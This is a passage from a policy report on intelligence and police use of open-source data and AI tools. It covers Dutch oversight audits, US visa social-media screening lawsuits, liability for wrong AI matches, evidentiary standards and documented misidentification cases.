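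### Bulk data sets in 2026

The CTIVD returned to related problems in its *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026), or report 84, adopted on 11 June 2026. A bulk data set is a large collection in which most of the data concerns people and organisations that the services are not investigating and never will. The inquiry was announced in September 2024, and the report names no specific review period, according to the interior ministry's memo *Kamerbrief inzake aanbieding rapport nr. 84 van de CTIVD* (Ministerie van BZK, 2026).

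In report 84, the committee examined how the services stored, opened and deleted data sets, some of which are public or bought. Report 74 had not covered this. Report 84 is not a second audit of OSINT tools, because it also covers data from hacking and from human agents, and it leaves out how the services acquired each set.

The committee found that staff had been able to access data in restricted sets without valid permission or after their permission had ended. The services discovered most of these incidents themselves and reported them. The committee blamed weak access controls and a patchwork of older computer systems that nobody managed centrally.

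The logs recorded who had requested which data, but often not whether that person was entitled to it at the time. Permission rules had changed, employees had moved between departments, and the system did not reliably keep a record of the earlier permissions and departments. The logs also did not distinguish between retrieving a record in a search and using it, so an auditor investigating a wrong report could identify who had retrieved a record but could not show which of them had relied on it.

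The committee's findings on actual use were more favourable. In the cases it studied, staff looked up specific details instead of browsing whole collections, and it found no irregular use. A sample contained none of the prohibited categories of data, such as medical information. The problems it found were mostly in the systems that control, record and limit use.

Dutch law applies different rules depending on how a service obtained a set:

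| | General powers | Special powers |
|---|---|---|
| Typical sources | Public or purchased data, informants, foreign services | Hacking, agents, telephone taps |
| Time limit | Review after 12, 24 or 36 months, depending on the access level | Destruction after 18 months unless extended |
| Who decides whether to keep the data | The head of the service | A minister, for one year at a time |
| Can the committee block an extension? | No | Yes |

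The services had put datasets acquired under general powers into restricted access levels more often than those acquired under special powers, which suggests that the stricter rules for special powers did not always cover the more sensitive data. A file bought from a broker can reveal as much as one obtained by hacking, and the CTIVD concluded that safeguards should depend on how far the data intrudes on privacy, not on how a service obtained it.

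The classification can also be wrong. In an earlier inquiry into undercover online agents, the CTIVD found that the MIVD had registered some data sets under the general power to use informants, even though an agent had acquired them. The mistake allowed the MIVD to keep the data longer.

### The argument over what is public

The services also consider how publicly accessible a dataset is when deciding who may use it. Report 84 found that they sometimes labelled a dataset as public when they could not establish that it was. They also applied the label to some datasets that were offered briefly online or sold, whatever the price. The committee did not call this unlawful, but thought the label indicated little about the harm, since anyone who looks may be able to find leaked data that its owners never agreed to publish.

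The Dutch government accepted most of this recommendation in its response of 1 July 2026, *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets*. The services now treat a dataset as non-public if its status is unclear, and a high price can count against calling it public. However, the government rejected the criticism that the test had been applied in a debatable way. Citing report 74, it argued that leaked or paid data could still qualify as public.

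Report 74 only partly supports this argument. Its legal framework drew on a proposed code of criminal procedure to define an open source, and that code counts paid databases as public even if few people can afford them. But the CTIVD pointed out that the intelligence law puts paid data in a different category from open sources. The distinction had no practical effect because neither category required authorisation.

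According to the framework, the rules are also inconsistent about leaked data. A service that acquired a whole leaked data set would have to assess it under the rules for bulk data, but those rules might not apply if it searched the same data through a vendor's tool, because the vendor would hold the data.

The government fully rejected one of the 13 recommendations. The committee had asked for a way to decide when the services should assess several data sets together, since analysts may later combine them. The government replied that the rules require a separate assessment of each set unless several sets really form one. It feared that a joint assessment would put even harmless sets under the strictest access levels.

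Separate assessments can miss the mosaic effect because each data set may seem harmless on its own, though the concern about administration is reasonable. A vendor's composite data set might be assessed as a whole because the vendor has already merged it, while the same files bought separately would normally be assessed separately.

The committee also recommended better data lineage, which is a record of where data came from, what happened to it and which intelligence reports used it. An agency that learned a source was false could then find every report that depended on it. The government agreed to investigate this, but said it would have to weigh the benefit against the storage needed.

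### A law still to come

The clearer legal basis that the committee requested in report 74 depends on a revision of the 2017 law. The Dutch government submitted an outline in September 2023, according to the CTIVD's *Jaarverslag 2023*. In January 2026 a new coalition promised to speed up the revision, and it plans to combine prior review and later oversight in a single body. In August 2026 the government told members of parliament that the bill was still forthcoming.

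Artificial intelligence could make these gaps more serious. Report 84 warns that it may increase both the usefulness of bulk data and the intrusion on privacy. In September 2025, the CTIVD announced an exploratory study of AI and automated data analysis. The committee said it would map what the services use and estimate the risks, then decide whether to investigate lawfulness.

*Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven't gotten their processes in order*, by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, goes further than Report 84 and claims that the services "appear to be training their own AI" with people's data. Report 84 found that departments had unlawfully exempted data used for supporting work from the rules on bulk data, and it gives improving models or applications as an example of such work. But it does not say that the services trained AI on the data. The Dutch government describes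 the exempted sets as mostly technical, with very little personal data.

Bits of Freedom has better evidence for its call for binding oversight. In one case, the committee was prepared to block the service's request to extend a data set's time limit. When the committee told the service this, the service withdrew the request and kept the data no longer than the original limit allowed. The committee has no such power over bought or public data sets.

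### American audits

Report 74 mentioned two American inquiries then under way. In one, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security examined how the border agency, the immigration enforcement agency and the Secret Service bought phone location data. The inspector general reported in September 2023 that all three had bought and used such data without first completing the privacy assessments that the law required.

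Some employees shared accounts and passwords, so a log entry could not reliably show who had run a search. Supervisors had not reviewed the logs properly. One border agency employee had used the data to track colleagues. The Dutch and American auditors both found that agencies had started using commercial data before assessing its effect on privacy. The American inquiry also examined how employees used the data, which helps to explain why it uncovered an individual case of misuse and report 74 did not.

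The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board ran the other inquiry, which covered the FBI's collection of open-source data. The board lost its quorum in January 2025, when the president dismissed three of its members. An outside overseer may have all the legal powers it needs but too few members to use them.

An expert panel advising the Director of National Intelligence found that the intelligence agencies themselves needed a better overview of what they bought. Its report, completed in January 2022 and released in June 2023, recommended that they catalogue their commercially available information. The Dutch committee similarly asked for a complete list of tools.

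Audits of open-source work can find too little reporting as well as too much surveillance. In March 2022 the Homeland Security inspector general reported that staff in the department's intelligence office had found specific threats online before the attack on the US Capitol, but issued no intelligence product about them until two days after it. Many staff were inexperienced, and some hesitated to report because the office had been criticised for its work on protests the summer before the attack. Automation did not cause the delay, and better collection software would not have helped much, because staff already had the information.

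### American rules on bought data

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's past location records from a telephone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the ruling applied to location data it bought. On this view, an agency can buy information from a broker without the warrant it would need to demand that information from a telephone company.

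The Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued a framework for commercially available information in May 2024. It directed agencies to consider the origin and sensitivity of data, and to protect sensitive collections with measures such as restricted access and records of searches. These rules address several weaknesses that the Dutch committee found. But the agencies apply the rules to themselves, and the framework does not cover local police or private investigators. It also does not create a new right to compensation for people whom an agency has misidentified.

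### Who answers for a wrong match

Suppose a European police force uses a tool that combines a composite data set with an LLM. The tool attributes threatening posts to the wrong man, an analyst accepts the match, and officers search his home. At least four parties contributed to the mistake:

| Party | What it controlled | Where it may have to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The data and the matching method | Data protection law and its contract with the police |
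| Analyst | The checks on the match and the wording of the report | Usually her employer, or a criminal court if she deliberately misused data |
| Police force | The choice of tool and the decision to search the home | Data protection law and claims for unlawful police action |
| Model developer | The general behaviour of the LLM | Mainly the EU's AI Act, but seldom for a single wrong answer |

The police force would usually be the easiest to hold responsible. Under the EU's 2016 directive on police data, it is normally the controller, the body that decides why and how to use personal data. It must take reasonable steps not to pass on inaccurate data, distinguish facts from personal assessments as far as possible, and be able to show that it followed the rules. The man can claim compensation for damage caused by unlawful use of his data, but a mistake does not automatically make that use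 unlawful.

Private companies fall under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A vendor that decides which data to collect is a controller and needs a legal basis even for data that people posted publicly. A vendor that only handles a police force's own data on the force's instructions has narrower duties. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a German credit agency's score could itself be an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it, so the agency can be responsible as well as the lender. The same reasoning might apply to an OSINT vendor whose match scores largely determine whether a bank accepts a customer.

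American law also allows some claims against companies that match names badly. The credit agency TransUnion used only first and last names to check consumers against a government list of terrorists and other sanctioned people. In 2021 the Supreme Court allowed 1,853 people to seek damages over the false alerts because TransUnion had sent their reports to other businesses, but it refused the same claim to another 6,332 whose misleading files had stayed inside the company. The consumers sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which covers reports used for purposes such as lending and employment, so the case gives no general remedy for errors in an intelligence tool.

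Model developers are harder to hold liable. The EU has dropped a proposed directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. Its revised rules on defective products expressly cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but they apply to losses such as injury and property damage. They do not cover an invasion of privacy on its own, which may be the main harm when someone is misidentified.

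### The AI Act and its exclusion

The AI Act regulates systems before they cause harm. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to provide documentation to companies that build products on those models. It also classes some police uses as high-risk, including assessing the reliability of evidence and certain kinds of profiling.

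A high-risk system must keep logs and allow effective human oversight, and the people overseeing it must be made aware of automation bias. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers moved to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing. The experiments on automation bias suggest that awareness alone will not prevent many errors, so preventing them will depend heavily on whether the police also give reviewers time and access to the underlying sources.

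The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company supplies them. If a vendor sold the same program to a police force and an intelligence service, the Act would cover only the police use. If an intelligence service lends its system to the police for ordinary criminal investigations, the Act covers that use too.

EU data protection law has a similar gap for national security. The Dutch services remain subject to their own law and to the European Convention on Human Rights. People can complain to a department of the CTIVD, but they have to suspect something first. According to the CTIVD, the minister must in principle consider after five years whether to notify people on whom a service has used certain special powers. This duty doesn't cover open-source collection, which is a general power even when it is systematic,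 so someone wrongly matched by an OSINT tool may never find out.

### What makes open-source evidence usable in court

Courts apply stricter tests to open-source material than many offices do, because the other side can challenge it. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, whoever presents an item must offer enough proof for a jury to find that it is what they claim. For instance, a screenshot of a profile may be a genuine copy of the page without proving who wrote it.

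In *United States v. Vayner* (2014), prosecutors presented the jury with a page from the Russian social network VK that carried the defendant's name, photograph and some details of his life. An American appeals court threw out his conviction because prosecutors had not shown that he created the page or controlled its contents. An automated tool might well have given the page a high match score on the same evidence, as one did with the dealer's account in the pump example.

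Besides authorship, a court will want to know where an item came from and whether anyone has altered it. The *Berkeley Protocol*, a guide to digital open-source investigations from the United Nations human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, tells investigators to record how and when they collected material and to preserve it. They can also calculate a hash, a short string of characters derived from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, so a matching hash shows that the copy in court is the one the investigator saved, though not that the video was genuine when it was uploaded.

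International judges have somewhat more freedom. At the International Criminal Court, they weigh an item's relevance and value as evidence against the unfairness it might cause. In 2017 the court issued an arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli that relied heavily on videos of executions posted on social media. An arrest warrant needs less proof than a conviction, and al-Werfalli was killed before he could be tried, so the videos were never fully challenged in court.

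Conclusions from an AI system raise a further difficulty because a program cannot be cross-examined. An American court can require an expert to show that a method is reliable and was applied reliably in the case. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed rule that would impose similar requirements on some machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. Those requirements could be hard to meet if a vendor keeps its matching method secret.

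An analyst can use the machine's answer as a lead and prove the fact separately. To show which account belongs to Tarn Valley Pumps Ltd, she would save the company's website and its link to the account, record the time and the hash, and be ready to explain in court what she did. The agent's log could show how she came to look there. If she matches the account through a composite data set, she has much less to present when neither she nor the vendor can say where the record came from.

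## Records of deployed systems and reported failures

Lawsuits sometimes force agencies to explain how they used open sources. The most detailed accounts so far come from two American cases about the social media of foreign students and other noncitizens. Companies, journalists and civil liberties groups have disclosed other systems, usually in less detail.

### Screening visa holders in the United States

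In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to ensure that noncitizens in the country "do not bear hostile attitudes" toward its citizens, culture or government. A second order dealt with antisemitism. In March the news site Axios reported that the State Department had started "Catch and Revoke", an initiative that would use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders.

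UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) collects much of the public evidence about this screening. The United Auto Workers and two other unions filed it against the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security, so it presents one side's case, but it cites contracts, internal cables and sworn testimony by officials.

According to the complaint, the State Department told consular officers in a June 2025 cable to review an applicant's "entire online presence", using search engines and any databases they had. Applicants for student and exchange visas had to set their social media profiles to public. In an earlier cable about people travelling to Harvard, the department had told officers to consider whether a private account suggested evasiveness. In December 2025 it extended the review to skilled workers on H-1B visas and their families. Some of this material is "publicly available"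 only because the government required people to make it public, so it fits the usual definition of open-source intelligence poorly.

Official statements imply that vetting covers millions of people. The State Department said in August 2025 that all 55 million visa holders were subject to "continuous vetting". NBC News reported that a Homeland Security task force was searching the social media histories of about 1.5 million foreign students. Citizenship and Immigration Services, which decides on green cards and work permits, plans to collect five years of social media usernames from nearly 3.5 million people a year.

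The same agency completed 12,502 social media checks in the 2025 fiscal year, or about one for every 277 of those people. Other agencies run their own checks, so the total is higher, but a person can clearly be "subject to vetting" without anyone having looked at their posts. A tool that scanned 55 million people and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them would produce about 550,000 false alerts.

UAW lists the software that the two departments have licensed. The descriptions below come mostly from the vendors' marketing.

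| Tool | What it is supposed to do | Users | A contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialNet (ShadowDragon) | Search more than 100 social networking sites | State Department, ICE | $90,354 (ICE, 2025) |
| Onyx (Fivecast) | Collect posts continuously, track "sentiment and emotion", rate a person's risk | ICE, border agency, airport security | $4.2 million (ICE, 2023) |
| Babel X (Babel Street) | Keep searching for new information about a person | State Department, Homeland Security | No amount given |
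| Dataminr | Search and analyse social media and news | State Department, border agency | $2.8 million (State Department, 2025) |
| Tangles (Penlink) | Identify faces, analyse sentiment, keep a watch list of accounts | ICE | $2.3 million (2025) |
| Zignal Labs | Analyse 8 billion posts a day and send selected ones to users | ICE | Five-year licence |

ICE is Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that arrests and deports people. Tangles came from Cobwebs, which Penlink acquired in 2023. In 2021, Meta removed about 200 accounts that it said Cobwebs and its customers operated. Meta also said that some customers had targeted activists and opposition politicians.

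A licence shows that an agency could use a tool, but not what it used the tool for. The unions allege that the government is using "these or other similar" technologies, but do not say which program examined which person. ICE also seems to need a lot of people for this work. In October 2025 it asked companies how they would staff two new teams of analysts to search social media, and how they would use AI to help the analysts. It had already awarded Palantir $30 million that April to build a platform called ImmigrationOS, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions Challenge Alleged Government Surveillance Program Targeting Noncitizens*.

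### Who made the decisions

The best evidence about individual decisions comes from an earlier case, which the American Association of University Professors and the Middle East Studies Association brought in Massachusetts. Judge William Young heard 15 witnesses in July 2025. As Young (2025), in *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law*, describes it, the process ran through several people:

1. Analysts at Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of ICE, wrote a report on a person from public and non-public sources.
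2. ICE's National Security Division reviewed the report and decided whether to refer the person to the State Department.
3. State Department staff reviewed the referral and made a recommendation to John Armstrong, the senior official for consular affairs.
4. Armstrong decided whether to revoke a visa. If the person was a permanent resident, or the government relied on foreign policy grounds, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had to decide personally.

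The investigators' intelligence office produces 25,000 to 30,000 reports a year, and 100 to 200 of them concerned the student protests. About ten analysts worked on these, some of them reassigned from counterterrorism and cybersecurity, according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Limits Government Actions Against Students, Scholars in Free Speech Case*. Their leaders gave them thousands of names to start with, and they relied heavily on the website of Canary Mission, an anonymous pro-Israel group. A small team working from another group's list is very different from automated monitoring of everyone's posts.

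The reported failures in these cases came after the research. The analysts' report on Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish graduate student at Tufts University, contained an opinion article about the war in Gaza that she had co-written for the student newspaper. A State Department official, Stuart Wilson, wrote to Armstrong that Homeland Security had provided no evidence of antisemitic activity or of public support for a terrorist organisation. Armstrong revoked her visa anyway, and agents arrested her on the street. An immigration judge later found that the government had not proved it could deport her. Better software would not have helped her, because the analysts had the right person and the right article, and a reviewer had noticed the weakness in the case.

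In another case, a finding seems to have become stronger as it moved up the chain of approval. The report on Badar Khan Suri, a researcher at Georgetown University, concluded that he "appears to post pro-Palestinian content". Rubio's later decision cited Homeland Security's assessment, "to which we defer", that Suri was "actively supporting Hamas terrorism". Officials who defer to an earlier assessment when they approve a decision add little supervision.

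Automating the first stage would not be simple either, because the officials had no clear definition of what they were looking for. UAW quotes Armstrong's testimony that he could not remember any concrete guidance on what counted as antisemitism. He also testified that calling Israel an "apartheid state" could count as support for terrorism. A developer can measure a classifier's precision only if people agree on which posts it should flag. Without that agreement, a vendor could not show that its tool worked, and anyone it flagged would find it hard to prove a mistake.

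### Where the lawsuits stand

Young ruled on 30 September 2025 that noncitizens lawfully in the country have the same free speech rights as citizens, and that the two departments had intentionally chilled the speech of the associations' noncitizen members. In January 2026 he declared the policy void. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio* records that he also gave members a remedy under which courts would presume retaliation if the government had changed a qualifying member's immigration status. Both sides appealed. In March Young refused to suspend most of his judgment during the appeal. The appeal was still pending in August, when civil liberties groups filed a brief listed on ACLU's *AAUP v. Rubio*.

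The unions' case, in New York, is at a much earlier stage. They want the court to stop both the surveillance and the deportations. The parties spent part of the spring arguing over whether the unions had standing to sue, as Law360's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America* reports. On 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein let the case go forward, according to the digital rights group EFF (2026). He has not ruled on whether the government did what the unions say. If the case reaches the exchange of evidence, the departments may have to disclose which tools they used and what those tools produced.

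Until then, the Massachusetts record is a poor guide to typical use. It covers a few people whose arrests the government publicised, and most of the decisions date from the spring of 2025, before several of the contracts in the table. Someone who is refused a visa abroad may never learn that a post was the reason, and is much less likely to sue. Mistaken identity would be especially hard to find, because an applicant who never sees the file can't point out that the account belongs to somebody else. The lawsuits can't show how often software selected the people officials examined, or how often those selections were wrong.

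### Keyword alerts at the Boston police

American police forces were buying social media monitoring tools well before language models. One product, Geofeedia, collected public posts from Twitter, Facebook and Instagram and let officers search them by place and keyword. In October 2016 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in California published records showing that the company had marketed it for monitoring protests and claimed about 500 public safety customers. The platforms cut off its access to their data.

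Records that the ACLU of Massachusetts obtained from the Boston police show how the department, one of those customers, used the software between 2014 and 2016. The software checked whether posts contained terms from lists written by officers. One list, labelled as Islamist extremist terminology, included the hashtag #MuslimLivesMatter and "ummah", an ordinary Arabic word for the community of Muslims. The alerts picked up a post by a city councillor. The tool matched words correctly, so the false alarms were the fault of whoever decided that these words were signs of extremism.

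Nobody had to approve such a search in advance, and because it covered anyone who used a listed term in public, there is no meaningful count of the people affected. The department planned to spend up to $1.4 million on a replacement but dropped the purchase in January 2017 after public objections. A language model would probably interpret "ummah" much better because it can use the rest of the sentence, but it would still follow an instruction to look for the wrong thing.

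### A monitoring tool that its developers debugged with ChatGPT

AI companies see a little of what their users build and have disclosed some attempts at surveillance. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned a group of accounts, probably from China, that had used ChatGPT to correct code and write sales material for a social media monitoring tool. According to this material, the tool would read posts and comments on platforms such as X, Facebook and Telegram, look for talk of protests about human rights in China, and send reports to the Chinese authorities, including embassies abroad.

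OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had used the tool or that an embassy had received a report. It found signs that the tool did its analysis with a version of Llama, Meta's downloadable model. A downloaded model keeps working even if the developer loses the ChatGPT account they used for programming help.

In October 2025 OpenAI described further requests from accounts that appeared to have links to Chinese government bodies. One user asked for help planning a "probe" that would scan foreign social media for political, ethnic and religious content. Another asked for a proposal for a system to compare the travel bookings of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, with police records. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had run either system.

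These reports are good evidence of what some officials or contractors wanted. They contain very little information about accuracy, the number of people covered or who would have approved an action. They also cover only users who discussed such plans with an American company, so an agency that ran a model on its own computers would not appear in them.

### Following people by hand in the Netherlands

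Covert monitoring doesn't require any of this technology. In April 2021 the Dutch newspaper NRC revealed that staff of the national coordinator for counterterrorism and security had for years used accounts under invented names to follow activists, religious leaders and political figures on social media, and had passed what they found to other authorities. The coordinator's job is to bring together the work of other bodies. It is not an intelligence service, and the CTIVD does not supervise it in the same way as the two services whose audits the last section described.

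The coordinator had no proper legal basis for collecting this personal information, and the government responded with a bill to provide one. The people concerned had not consented to official attention and could not correct what the office wrote about them. Because staff did all of this work themselves, choosing and reading each account and writing something down, the number of people harmed stayed fairly small.

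In the Dutch, Boston and visa cases, people used different tools but all decided to monitor lawful opinions, and outsiders found out only through journalists, records requests or a court. Automation reduced the work needed to act on that decision. It may also make the decision easier to hide, because search terms or a model's instructions can stay inside a vendor's system, whereas an analyst who monitors people through a false account at least knows she is doing it.

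### Mistaken identity, with and without software

People made serious mistakes without AI after the bombing of the Boston Marathon on 15 April 2013. Thousands of volunteers on Reddit and other sites searched photographs of the crowd for people with suspicious bags. After the FBI published pictures of two suspects on 18 April, some users decided that one of them looked like Sunil Tripathi, a student who had been missing for a month. A false rumour that the police had named him on their radio then spread on Twitter, and several journalists repeated it. His family received abuse on the page they had set up to look for him. Tripathi had died before the attack, and searchers found his body a few days after the rumour spread.

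The volunteers made most of the same errors that earlier sections attributed to software. They treated a resemblance as a match and took the rumour's repetition as confirmation. Professionals did little better. The *New York Post* had put two innocent spectators on its front page, one of them a 17-year-old runner.

The Boston police commissioner said that facial recognition had not identified the two bombers, although official databases contained pictures of both. Klontz and Jain, two computer scientists at Michigan State University, later tested three systems by searching for the suspects among a million other faces. One system ranked a photograph of the younger brother first. None did well with the elder, who had worn sunglasses. Comparing the software with the crowd, which accused an innocent person, only on false accusations would make the software look better than it was, because it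 would ignore the missed identifications.

Face search is now much more accurate and draws on open sources. Clearview AI has copied billions of pictures from public websites. A police officer can submit one image and receive a list of similar faces with links. The company says officers must treat a result as a lead and confirm it independently.

In 2022 a detective near New Orleans used the service to try to identify a man who had bought designer handbags with a stolen card. It suggested Randal Quran Reid, who lived in Georgia and said he had never been to Louisiana. According to *The New York Times*, the request for an arrest warrant attributed the identification to a "credible source" and did not mention facial recognition. Police in Georgia arrested Reid on his way to a Thanksgiving meal, and he spent almost a week in jail. The authorities dropped the case after his lawyers sent pictures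 that showed differences between him and the buyer, such as a mole on Reid's face.

The software made the first mistake by ranking the wrong man highly. The detective then failed to check whether Reid had been in Louisiana, and the wording of the request kept the judge from asking how good the match was. Anyone could have compared the photographs and seen the mole. If the detective had made those checks, the error would have wasted a few hours of police work and Reid might never have known about it.

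So far there are only scattered trials of AI agents. *Искусственный интеллект в кибербезопасности*, Antipov's November 2026 post on a Russian security blog, describes tests of OpenPlanter, a free agent that matches records and builds profiles of people. For one oil company manager, it returned general information and the wrong social media account. It did better with a well-known executive. At another company, it failed to find one employee and found the job title of a second on LinkedIn, along with other details that still needed checking. The testers used free models, so the results are weak evidence about the best systems, but most people an agency might look up are more like the obscure manager than the well-known executive.

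These cases can't show whether software or people misidentify someone more often, because nobody counts the searches that ended correctly and newspapers rarely report machine errors that an analyst caught in time. The cases do suggest that a wrong match becomes dangerous when someone with the power to act on it skips an ordinary check.

### What the systems have achieved

Agencies say they need this screening because missing one person can be catastrophic. Armstrong told the Massachusetts court, as Young records, that if officials get such decisions wrong, "you get the Boston Bomber". The Boston case partly supports this argument. The FBI had looked into the elder of the two bombers in 2011, after a warning from Russia, and closed the inquiry. The following year he posted extremist videos on a public YouTube account, so continuous monitoring might have given the FBI a reason to look again.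 But a great many people who share such videos never attack anyone, and the important account is easier to identify after an attack than before it.

The few official evaluations of visa and immigration screening are less encouraging than the claim by Ghioni and colleagues that newer techniques give practitioners more accurate results more quickly. In 2017 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reviewed early trials and found that the department had set no criteria for judging whether they worked. In one trial, officers did better by hand than with Citizenship and Immigration Services' automated tool. The agency concluded that the tool was not a workable option because the accounts it found often did not belong to the applicant.

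ICE had a similar experience with a more ambitious plan for software that would predict which visa applicants might commit crimes or contribute to society. It gave up the plan in 2018 and chose to hire more people instead. Current models would do far better than the tools of that time at reading posts and matching accounts, but there are too few attackers to test whether the models can pick out future ones. The American departments may have evidence of plots they stopped, but they have not published enough of it for outsiders to weigh the benefit against the false alarms.

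Journalists and human rights investigators have better-documented successes, partly because they publish their methods. Di Salvo (2026), in *Turning OSINV inside the machine*, notes that they have spent a decade turning public data into evidence of war crimes, environmental harm and human rights abuses. Much of this was slow manual work. For example, in 2018 the BBC matched the outline of a mountain ridge in a video to a place in northern Cameroon and showed that soldiers had killed two women and two young children there. The government had called the video fake, but a military court later convicted several of the soldiers.

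A 2023 investigation by *The New York Times* combined automated detection with human review to find out whether Israel had dropped 2,000-pound bombs in parts of southern Gaza where it had told civilians to go. Reporters trained a program to look for craters in satellite images, and it marked more than 1,600 possible ones. They checked each by eye, discarded shadows, water towers and older damage, and measured the remaining craters. They counted 208 wide enough to suggest bombs of that size.

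The reporters could check everything because the program had reduced a large area to 1,600 places, and a false hit wasted about a minute of their time and hurt nobody. The objects they were counting also stay in place and have a known size. Screening people for "hostile attitudes" has none of these advantages.

Clearview, a facial recognition tool with a poor reputation, can help defendants as well as harm them. In Florida, Andrew Conlyn was charged with vehicular homicide because the police thought he had been driving when a car crashed and killed his friend. A passer-by had pulled him from the passenger seat, but nobody had taken the man's name. In 2022, Conlyn's lawyers ran a picture of the passer-by from a police camera through Clearview and found him within seconds, and the prosecutors dropped the charge. Here too a person confirmed the match, because the lawyers could ask the man whether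 he had been there.

### What people post when they expect monitoring

The unions in the New York case surveyed their members about the government's monitoring. More than 1,000 United Auto Workers (UAW) members replied, and 770 had already heard of it. Of those, 471 (61 percent) said they had changed what they did on social media as a result, according to the UAW.

| | Knew of the monitoring | Changed their social media use | Share |
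|---|---|---|---|
| Said they were noncitizens | 257 | 217 | 84% |
| Everyone else | 513 | 254 | 50% |

Half of the 770 had decided at least once not to post something. Others had removed posts (178), deleted accounts (122) or changed an account so that it no longer identified them (87), and 313 said they were less willing to appear in pictures that other people might put online. The 50 percent figure for everyone else is perhaps the most striking, since most of these people presumably could not be deported. Many feared for noncitizen friends, students or colleagues.

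The percentages are certainly higher than they would be for the public, or even for the whole union. Only about one in a thousand members replied, and people who felt strongly had more reason to reply. The survey came from organisations that were suing over the policy, and it defined the monitoring as including a search for criticism of the Trump administration. Respondents had also seen news of arrests. Their answers therefore reflect the fear of detention as much as the fear of being watched, and they can't show whether the use of AI made any difference.

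Some independent research suggests the same. In Stoycheff's 2016 experiment, 255 people read an invented Facebook post about American air strikes. Reminding them of government surveillance made those who thought their opinion was unpopular less willing to express it. A study by Penney from the same year measured behavior rather than stated willingness. It found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by about 20 percent after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American internet surveillance in June 2013. However, people may react differently when they post under their own names than when they read.

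There is less evidence that people falsify what they post. The people in Bayerl and Akhgar's research only considered doing so, and may never have posted anything false. There is some sign of similar behavior in the union survey, where 26 of the 27 members who had made a private account public, mostly because they feared trouble otherwise, had also taken steps to limit who could see what they said. An officer who opened one of those accounts would find a public profile, as the rules require, but the owner might already have removed anything useful.
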